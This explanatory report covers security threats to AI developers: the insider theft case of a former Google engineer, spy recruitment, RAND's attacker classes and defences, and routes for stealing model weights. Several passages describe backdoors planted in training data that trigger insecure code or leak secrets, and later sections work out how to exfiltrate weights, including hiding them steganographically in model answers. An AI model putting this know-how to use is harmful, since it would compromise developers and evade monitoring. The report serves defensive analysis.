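# Data poisoning, model-weight theft, malware and insider espionage as threats to AI developers

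## What AI developers have to protect, and from whom

Companies that build advanced AI models have to protect the trained models, the techniques for making them, and the accounts and machines that give access to both. They also have to protect their training data, which outsiders can tamper with. Potential attackers range from lone hobbyists to foreign intelligence services, and some may already work for the company.

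*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (Axios, March 2024) covered spies and disloyal employees in the same month that US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer over stolen AI secrets. The article described insider threats and espionage as "only a sliver" of the cybersecurity threats that AI companies face. Matt Keating, a principal in the AI practice of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, named the others as malware (software written to steal, cause damage or give unauthorised access), theft of the model, and poisoning of the training data.

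Keating's list is one line long, with no figures or ranking. "Sliver" could mean a small share of the kinds of threat or of the danger, and the article supports only the first reading. Its other interviewees considered insiders a very hard problem. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the reporter that it would be hard to catch them without constant cameras or checks at the door.

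### How a model is made, and where an attacker can reach it

An AI model of this kind is a network of simple processing nodes. It stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes, and anyone with a copy of the final weights can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a finished product, though in practice the stages overlap.

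Developers start by gathering text, code and images from across the internet, then filter out duplicates and harmful material. Anyone can publish a web page or a public code repository, so an outsider can plant crafted examples there without breaking into anything. This is the easiest form of data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) compares it to "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the planted examples survive the filters or end up in the training run.

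In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage exposes the company's code and machines as well as its data. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, and an intruder could steal one or swap it for an altered version. They could also put bugs into the training software to slow the project down.

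Fine-tuning, part of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls post-training, then shapes the raw model with smaller sets of worked examples and human ratings. Most of this material is private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access. But Banerjee and Aarne note that when a company trains on user feedback, outsiders can prompt the model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up. They also suspect that companies vet private fine-tuning data less strictly than text from the open web, which would make it easier to poison for anyone who gains access.

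Next, developers combine the model with a chat interface, filters and web access, and put the result online. Customers reach it through a website or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. The weights are now on servers that accept requests from strangers. The prompts and documents that customers send are worth stealing too. So are credentials, the passwords and keys that staff and programs use to log in, because they give access to nearly everything else. Outsiders can also collect the model's answers and train a copy on them, a technique called distillation. After release, the developer keeps updating the product, often with more fine-tuning, which creates new chances to tamper with the model.

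The American research organisation RAND (2024) concentrated on weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* because they hold, in one place, the results of expensive computing, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its basic design and enough computing power. However, the files run to terabytes, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size.

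Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND work to cover them. Insights are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a casual conversation. But a thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use one. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that thieves can repurpose stolen AI work quickly because it is code, whereas those who steal chip secrets still need the resources to build hardware. His point applies more to a finished model than to a training method.

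### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security sorts harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and free of tampering, and availability means that they work when people need them. Banerjee and Aarne give an AI example of each kind of breach: stealing a model's weights, planting a backdoor in a model (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger), and knocking a data centre offline with a flood of traffic.

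Weight theft breaches confidentiality but leaves the original model working as before. Data poisoning is mainly an attack on integrity, but it can also breach confidentiality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoning a model so that, once triggered, it reveals its developer's secrets. Poisoning can also harm availability by making a model useless to its customers. Malware can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, depending on whether it copies files, alters them or locks them. Insiders can also damage any of the three, using whatever access they have.

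Security research has covered confidentiality, integrity and availability unevenly. RAND studied only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and left training-data poisoning out of its catalogue of attacks. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market pressure takes care of availability, because outages cost money immediately, but that no one has built a comparable framework for integrity. They were writing to fill that gap, so they had reason to emphasize it, but RAND's stated scope supports their main point. The best-developed vocabulary for describing attackers therefore comes from work on stealing models, and it fits tampering less well.

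### One incident, four headings

Suppose an AI company employs an engineer whose parents live in a country with an aggressive intelligence service. An officer visits the parents, and the engineer understands the visit as a threat. She plugs a USB stick from the officer into her work laptop. A program on the stick records her passwords, and over the next month the officer's colleagues use them to copy the weights of the company's newest model. Before they leave, they add 300 crafted examples to the dataset for the next round of fine-tuning, so that the next model will write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request.

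The case is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. It is a single incident involving an insider, malware, weight theft and data poisoning. The engineer is an attacker, though an unwilling one. The program on the stick is a means of attack, the 300 examples are a form of tampering, and the stolen weights are an outcome. A company that filed its incidents under the headings in the Axios article would record this one four times. If it allowed only one heading per incident, its statistics would depend on which heading it chose.

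Each piece can also occur without the others. An outsider can trick an employee into giving up a password, or poison a public web page from home, and an engineer can leave with a memorized training method without using malware. Insiders are a type of attacker and malware is a tool, so it makes little sense to ask which is the bigger threat. RAND uses the term "attack vector" for a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 of them and stress that a real campaign will usually chain several together.

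### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacking operations by their resources into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each budget in the table is for one operation against one target.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the company |
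| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major attack infrastructure and no access; for an insider, the reverse |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
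| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND worked out these round numbers in consultation with experts and describes them as thresholds along a continuum. Each class includes the abilities of the ones below it. RAND says the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that those states care about most. The budgets probably make state attackers look more constrained than they are, because a state that has already developed its tools pays only the extra cost of reusing them.

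A private company is poorly equipped to defend against the attackers in the bottom two rows. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, concluded that AI labs face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. Several of the people who wrote it work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that market. But this conclusion doesn't depend on trusting them, since few corporate security teams could expect to hold off 1,000 specialists for years.

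Insiders fit awkwardly in the table's OC3 category, which otherwise means ten professionals with up to $1 million, major infrastructure and no existing access. An insider may be a single researcher who has a staff badge but no hacking skills. RAND groups syndicates and insiders together because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The security level that RAND pairs with OC3 therefore includes both sets of measures. The grouping does not imply that syndicates and insiders are equally common or do equal damage.

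A hacker who has stolen an employee's login looks like that employee to the company's systems. A company can therefore hinder both employees who try to steal the weights and hackers posing as employees by letting fewer people access the weights directly and having everyone else work through software that resists copying.

An insider may have little money but already has valid credentials and knows the systems, whereas an outside attacker must first get past the company's defences. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which deals with hidden triggers in AI models, says that legitimate access makes it easier to poison a training set, insert a trigger or steal the weights.

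The OC3 label can mislead when someone else is directing the insider. The engineer with the USB stick would count as OC3 if she acted alone, but the operation is at least OC4 if an intelligence service supplies the malware and does the copying. A company that had prepared only for a disgruntled employee would not be ready for that.

### Kinds of insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had" authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees.

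Malicious insiders act for gain or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion. Some work with an outside group, and some take the job in order to spy. An insider's opportunities depend partly on seniority. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, while junior researchers handle the training data and weights directly and attract less notice.

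Some insiders do the same damage because they are coerced. The Axios article mentions employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying, and RAND lists extortion beside bribery among its attack vectors. CISA has no separate category for coerced insiders. Its closest category is "collusive" threats, which it classes as malicious, and it attributes malicious threats to personal gain or a wish to harm. The engineer in the invented case has neither motive. She could pass a background check that looks for debts and grudges, and the pressure might begin only years after she was hired.

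Careless insiders intend no harm. CISA separates the negligent, who know the rules and ignore them, from people who make an honest mistake, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. For AI companies, the larger worry may be staff who say too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered 20 experts on AI and security, who consistently put human intelligence (getting secrets through people) at the top of their concerns. A major part of that risk was staff revealing secrets in casual conversation or conference presentations. Such disclosures mostly endanger algorithmic insights, since several terabytes of weights are too much to give away by talking.

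CISA's definition of an insider covers former insiders because it includes the word "had". Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency revised its wider guidance in September 2026, adding material on remote work and on "adverse employee separations", meaning departures on bad terms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to the attack vectors for insights, and found no direct equivalent in the earlier work on weights. A company can close employees' accounts the afternoon they leave, which ends their own access to the weights, but they will still remember how the training method works.

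## How insiders steal secrets from AI companies

The best publicly documented case of an insider stealing from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential files for about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The judge overturned half of his convictions that August and sentenced him for the rest in September.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop the supercomputing data centres where it trains and runs large AI models, so his job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the material he took included details of Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The department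 lists no model weights, so the files would reveal a great deal about how Google builds its machines but would not enable anyone to run its models.

Ding began copying on 21 May 2022, according to the indictment as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* says he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. This required no hacking. It probably helped him that pasting text into a new file leaves behind any label or tracking mark attached to the original, and that traffic from a Google laptop to Google's own cloud service may have looked ordinary.

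Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in a new indictment in 2025, and 1,255 documents totaling roughly 14,000 pages by the post-trial hearings. After the verdict, the Department of Justice cited "more than two thousand pages", which may include only the pages that held trade secrets.

Within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young technology company in China. Prosecutors said he was offered a salary of about $14,800 a month, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan.

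Ding was less discreet in China. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes him pitching to investors from a stage in Beijing in November 2023. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document he circulated that month, which mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that while he was away, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

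Google became suspicious in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload and seven months after the last. That month Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. Google took his laptop on 4 January 2024, the day before he planned to resign, according to Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*, a Danish report on the charges. A company spokesman said that Google had strict safeguards against the theft of its secrets and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. But the safeguards did not catch a year of uploads or reveal that Ding was running a company in another country and advertising it in public.

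### What the court found

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, prosecutors replaced it with a 14-count indictment, which charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

Theft of trade secrets can be for the benefit of anyone other than the owner, whereas economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The government need not have asked for the theft; Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the defence's argument to the contrary before the trial, Courthouse News reported.

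Prosecutors had some evidence of intent. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, which encourages people to bring their skills to China, and wrote that he wanted to help the country reach the international level in computing power. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government. But this evidence came from the autumn of 2023, and the uploads had ended that spring. Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the whole plan in mind since May 2022, and that the download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

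On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. After the verdict the FBI had called the case the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, which is no longer true. The case still counts as an insider theft, but not as a proven operation by a foreign state.

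On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and a little over $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Ding's career was already over. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and said that the usual range of zero to six months would not reflect its seriousness. But each count carried a maximum of ten years. An engineer who stole secrets about detecting missile launches received 46 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Ding's sentence is discouraging for anyone who expects criminal law to deter employees of AI companies.

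Courts only see the thieves whom companies catch, and Ding was unusually easy to notice. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree". Google might never have noticed an employee who copied fewer files and didn't advertise them. The case is good evidence that a simple method can work for a long time at a rich and technically capable company, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens.

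Insiders can also take secrets to domestic competitors. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok chatbot as he prepared to leave for OpenAI. This is one company's allegation in a civil suit, so it deserves less weight than a jury's verdict. But AI companies constantly hire from one another, and a local competitor can use a stolen method at least as well as a start-up in Shanghai.

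Prosecutors have won economic espionage cases in other industries. A jury in New York State convicted Ji Wang, a fibre-laser expert who stole defence research from his employer and hoped to start a business in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. In such cases, prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended to help a foreign government, even if he also wanted to start a company.

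### How spies gain an insider

Nobody proved that anyone recruited Ding. He made his first upload before the talks with Rongshu that prosecutors described, and he seems to have acted on his own ambition. But intelligence services have ways of getting insiders to steal when they otherwise would not, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list them in the RAND report on algorithmic insights.

The most familiar way to steal secrets is to pay or persuade someone who already has access. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for money, and Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba because of her political views. A recruiter might win over an AI company's employee by offering a large payment, appealing to a belief that the technology belongs to everyone, or just asking for a favour.

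A spy can extort an employee by first creating something to threaten her with. He asks her for something that seems harmless, such as an internal document that isn't very secret. Once she has sent it, he tells her that she has committed a serious offence and that he will report her unless she keeps cooperating. She now has a reason to hide the contact from her employer, which makes the next demand easier. In harsher cases, spies threaten the employee's relatives. Spies also start long romantic relationships with people who have access to secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the small frontier AI research community, with its regular conferences and meetups, offers good opportunities for this.

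A government can train its own agent and help them become a strong candidate for a sensitive job, instead of recruiting an existing employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as costly but highly effective. The agent has a genuine CV and passes the interviews on merit, so the company has little to detect.

North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. Accomplices in the United States receive the work laptops and keep them running at home, so the workers appear to be in the country. The US government has prosecuted several of these accomplices. The wages help fund the North Korean state, and US officials say some workers have also copied their employers' code and demanded money to keep it private. Income seems to be the main aim, and a contractor hired this way may never have access to an AI company's most valuable secrets.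 But North Korea has placed many workers without the years of preparation a traditional agent needs. The scheme depends on remote hiring, so meeting candidates in person and checking their documents would stop much of it.

A foreign investor or business partner can put pressure on the company itself by investing on friendly terms, waiting until the company depends on the money, and then asking for access. The employees who then hand over information may be following their managers' instructions. The US Justice Department has accused Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, of using legitimate business relationships to steal trade secrets.

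The hardest method to notice is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards the information he wants. At a conference poster session, for instance, he might remark that a certain training method always fails on large models, and wait for a researcher to correct him. Because there is no bribe or break-in, she may think it was an ordinary conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI research has a culture of open discussion, and that researchers often do not know which technical details their employer considers secret.

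### Why training methods are easy to steal

Elicitation works much better for stealing algorithmic insights than weights, since a useful change to the training process may amount to a few lines of code or a couple of sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its central idea, a way for the model to weigh how much each word in a text bears on the others, could have been overheard in a phone call. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Weights are also valuable, but their size makes them somewhat harder to steal, and a company can't count on similar protection for its insights.

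Insights exist in many copies, so a thief can take a document, copy some code or get an employee talking over dinner. The copies tend to pile up in abandoned experiments, conference drafts and slides for senior managers. RAND's second level of protection requires a company to ban weights from staff laptops, but a company can't ban knowledge that people need for their daily work.

Ding's files fall partly outside this category. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude computing hardware from their definition, so the chip designs don't count, although software that coordinates training across thousands of chips comes close to meeting it. Ding also took thousands of pages, which left a trail that investigators could follow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless illustrate the risk from former employees with a 2025 indictment that matches his case. This is an odd choice, because Ding copied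 the files while he still worked at Google.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, for as long as the method stays ahead of what others know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. A competitor who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made each of its own language models far more useful, provided it had the chips and engineers to train them.

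These properties help explain why the experts RAND consulted put human intelligence first. The consultation centred on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten people attended in person and ten took part separately. Two weeks beforehand, the researchers had asked participants to rate how feasible each attack was for each of the five classes of attacker, and how well security measures would work against it. They converted these ratings to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' strength with the defenders' to find where the proposed protections were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

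The participants rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. An amateur with $1,000 can't break modern encryption but can strike up a conversation. The ranking deserves some caution, though, because it is based on what 20 people considered feasible and worrying, not on a count of actual incidents. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The question was also about insights, which are unusually vulnerable to this kind of theft. I expect the ranking is sound for training methods, but it is much weaker evidence that spies are the top threat to weights or training data.

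### Compartments, vetting and monitoring

A company that wants to protect its methods first needs an inventory of what they are, where the copies are, and who can open them. Without one, it can't tell what its other defences should cover. The inventory is tedious to make and goes out of date quickly, because research produces new documents every day.

The next step is to divide the secrets so that no employee knows all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and make it the centre of their scheme, whose five levels match the five classes of attacker. They illustrate it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on another team, who chooses the training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

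With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the insider downloads it to her laptop. Level 1 adds secure logins and encrypted messages, but she and every other employee can still open the training team's files. At level 2, she has to ask for information, and the head of the training team sends her a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe.

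Level 3, designed to stop organised criminals and insiders, formalises this habit. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone with access to the recipe writes a sanitised summary and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Software then raises an alert because the sender's and recipient's compartments have never exchanged anything before. An insider who asked one team after another for material would leave a pattern that the company could see.

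At level 4, two people have to approve the request, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and her copy of the summary has a unique mark so the company can trace a leak to her. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an administrator, and staff bring the answer on a storage device to an agreed handover point.

Each level is more burdensome than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to cause little disruption and think that many AI companies may have them already. Level 3 slows work noticeably. Level 4 adds reviews of publications and social media posts, limits on foreign travel, mandatory holidays (so that whoever fills in may notice irregularities) and a duty to report personal relationships. At level 5, nobody may work on the protected methods from home, and some staff might have to live on site. Strict compartments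 also make it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress.

The experts argued more about these trade-offs than about technical questions. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. On the measures that would most disrupt research, both sides accepted that strong security would be expensive and that weaker security would leave a gap, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the expense.

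Vetting costs less, but a background check at hiring covers only what happened before then. It would probably have revealed nothing useful about Ding, who had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload. Repeated checks can find later changes, but they require employees to tell their employer about debts, relationships and travel for as long as they stay.

Monitoring fits the Ding case best. Level 3 calls for limits on copying text and capturing screens, software that blocks the transfer of sensitive data, and tools that learn each employee's normal behavior and flag departures from it. Controls like these could have stopped Ding from copying material from internal documents into a notes application and then moving it to a private account. But monitoring also produces false alarms, and employees may resent having their typing tracked. It also can't detect what an employee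 reveals in conversation outside work. To prevent those leaks, a company has to rely on training, clear rules about which topics are secret, and an exit interview that reminds people what they may not take with them.

RAND's levels come from expert judgement, and no company has published a test of the full scheme against real spies. I trust the advice on levels 1 to 3 more than the rest because it draws on measures that defence contractors and other regulated companies already use.

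### Suspicion by national origin

Many of the best-known cases involve people born in China. Critics object that watching Chinese staff more closely, or not hiring them, would punish thousands of innocent people for the conduct of a few. It could also weaken the company, because AI developers recruit worldwide and skilled researchers who feel distrusted can take their knowledge to a competitor or back to China.

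The US government's record supports the objection. Under the China Initiative, which began in the first Trump administration, the Justice Department brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin. Most of them failed, according to The Wire China, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, whom prosecutors had accused of defrauding NASA by hiding ties to a Chinese institution. The American Institute of Physics reported critics' complaint that the department was prosecuting people who had at worst made minor administrative mistakes. Feng "Franklin" Tao of the University of Kansas was convicted on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court later reversed the last, according to the Associated Press article *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*.

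Defenders of closer scrutiny reply that Ding's case was different because he stole valuable documents, whereas prosecutors alleged only that Hu and Tao had concealed something. Ding's lawyers claimed that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, but Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, often through relatives at home. An employer who refuses to discuss this leaves the targeted employees to deal with it alone. Staff with family in such countries need someone at work they can tell about a threat without losing their job. If the company treats them as suspects, they are less likely to report threats, which makes extortion easier.

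The strictest protections sort people by nationality. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest limiting certain insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. That rule would probably have kept Ding, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States, away from such material. It would also have excluded every honest foreign colleague, and it would not have stopped Hanssen or Montes, both US citizens with security clearances.

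To protect most of its secrets, a company does better to watch employees' conduct than their country of birth. Ding uploaded confidential text to a private account, hid a second job, raised money for a competing business and, according to prosecutors, lent out his badge. Google could have investigated any of these without knowing where he was born, and the same checks would apply to an American engineer leaving for a competitor.

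## How model weights could be stolen

Linwei Ding took thousands of pages from Google, but the Justice Department's list of what he took includes no model weights. To steal weights, a thief would have to find a copy, gain access to it, and move a file far larger than Ding's documents out of the company unnoticed.

### Where the copies are

RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect its weights. The first is training, when the weights are stored on the cluster of chips that is adjusting them. In the next three, researchers experiment on the finished model, employees use it for their own work, and customers reach it through the public API. In the fifth, on-premises deployment, another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

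A popular model needs many inference servers, the machines that load the weights and produce answers, so there are many working copies of the weights. Some of these copies are on other companies' machines. In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee that their models can run on outside infrastructure that the companies do not fully control, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report on the hearing. They were explaining why they could not always switch off a dangerous model, not discussing theft, but a developer that can't switch off a copy probably also has to rely on the host to guard it.

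RAND's fifth and highest security level keeps every copy of the weights on machines with no connection to the outside world, except copies in production use. Those copies need a connection so that customers can send questions to the model and receive answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) notes that providers often let hundreds of gigabytes a day pass in and out of their data centres for this purpose. A company can close most other routes, but it needs this one to sell access to its model. In 2024, RAND concluded that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and called for new hardware that would let companies serve customers while meeting it.

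### From the first break-in to a working copy

RAND lists 38 attack vectors that could help someone steal weights, and sorts them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses flaws in software to make a company's machine carry out the attacker's instructions |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricks staff, guesses passwords or finds keys that someone left exposed |
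| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaks or forges the encryption and login checks themselves |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a badly configured server, a less secure copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, sends prompts that make a server run code, or copies a model from its answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Taps communications, picks up stray signals from equipment or reaches machines that are cut off from the internet |
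| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Gets to the hardware, by anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Comes in through equipment, outside code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extorts or places employees, or puts pressure on the company itself |

RAND included an attack vector if it found a real case of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The categories are not stages of an attack, and an intruder might use the same one more than once. For example, one stolen password might get the intruder into the company, and another might open the storage that holds the weights.

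Intruders often start with systems far removed from the data they want. When hackers broke into the password manager LastPass, they began with an employee's personal computer, which was running an outdated version of media software with a flaw the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. The hackers who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

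Intruders then try to gain wider access. At LastPass, the hackers installed a program that recorded the employee's keystrokes, then used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. At Target, the intruders used the contractor's connection to reach more sensitive parts of the network. In an AI company, an intruder might move from an ordinary staff account to one that manages servers. RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or the legal department bypass the usual controls in an emergency. This access can cover every relevant encryption key, and some of the departments that hold it know little about security.

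The intruder then has to reach the weights. Even when a company encrypts its stored copies, a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder can look for the key or a running server. An intruder can also look for a copy that someone made for an experiment and forgot, which the main copy's protections don't cover. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, as much as several very large models would take up.

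Model weights are large, so copying them out is the step that differs most from ordinary data theft. An insider in the data centre might carry them out on a drive, while a remote intruder has to send them over the network.

Finally, the thief has to run the model. RAND thinks the thief might infer its design from the structure of the weights. A 2-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, a large purchase for an amateur but a small one for a technology company or a state. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate.

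### How long the transfer takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Transferring it at one gigabit per second (125 megabytes per second) takes about 4.4 hours, so an intruder who began late in the evening could finish before most of the staff arrived for work. At 1 megabyte per second, the transfer takes about 23 days.

Companies often store each parameter in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. At half a byte per parameter, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and the transfer takes a quarter as long, about 1.1 hours at the faster speed and 5.8 days at the slower one.

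The simplest defence specific to weights is therefore to limit how much data can leave the servers that hold them. The limit only has to make theft slow enough for someone to notice. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish between thefts that end before anyone can react, thefts over days or weeks that give a security team time to step in, and leaks over months or years. If a theft takes years, the model may no longer be worth having by the end.

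The limit has to cover the servers' combined traffic. If an intruder controlled 10,000 servers, each would have to send only 200 megabytes of the 2-terabyte file, which would take 200 seconds at 1 megabyte a second.

A company can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers use, though. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) considered a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. By their figures, this text comes to 3 terabytes a day, and their example model, with 1.8 trillion parameters, takes up 3.6 terabytes. A thief who could use the whole allowance would copy the model in little more than a day. So the company also needs software that inspects outgoing traffic and blocks anything that doesn't look like an answer to a customer.

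The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate customers. Others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Who is right may depend on the product, because a service that generates video must send far more data than one that writes text.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A thief can get past traffic inspection with steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. An intruder who controls an inference server could slightly alter the model's answers so that the wording of each one encodes a small piece of the weights. Accomplices with customer accounts would collect the answers and reassemble the pieces.

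Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this would take as:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model like GPT-4, they assume that the thief controls at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of users, and that at most one tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. With those maximums, the formula gives the following times.

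| What each user receives per day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of product affects the speed of theft even more than compression does. Adding a single image a day makes the theft about fifty times faster, because images are much larger than text. A company can reduce the thief's advantage by generating images, voice and video on separate machines and letting only text leave the servers that hold the language model. The first row of the table would then apply to an intruder on one of those servers.

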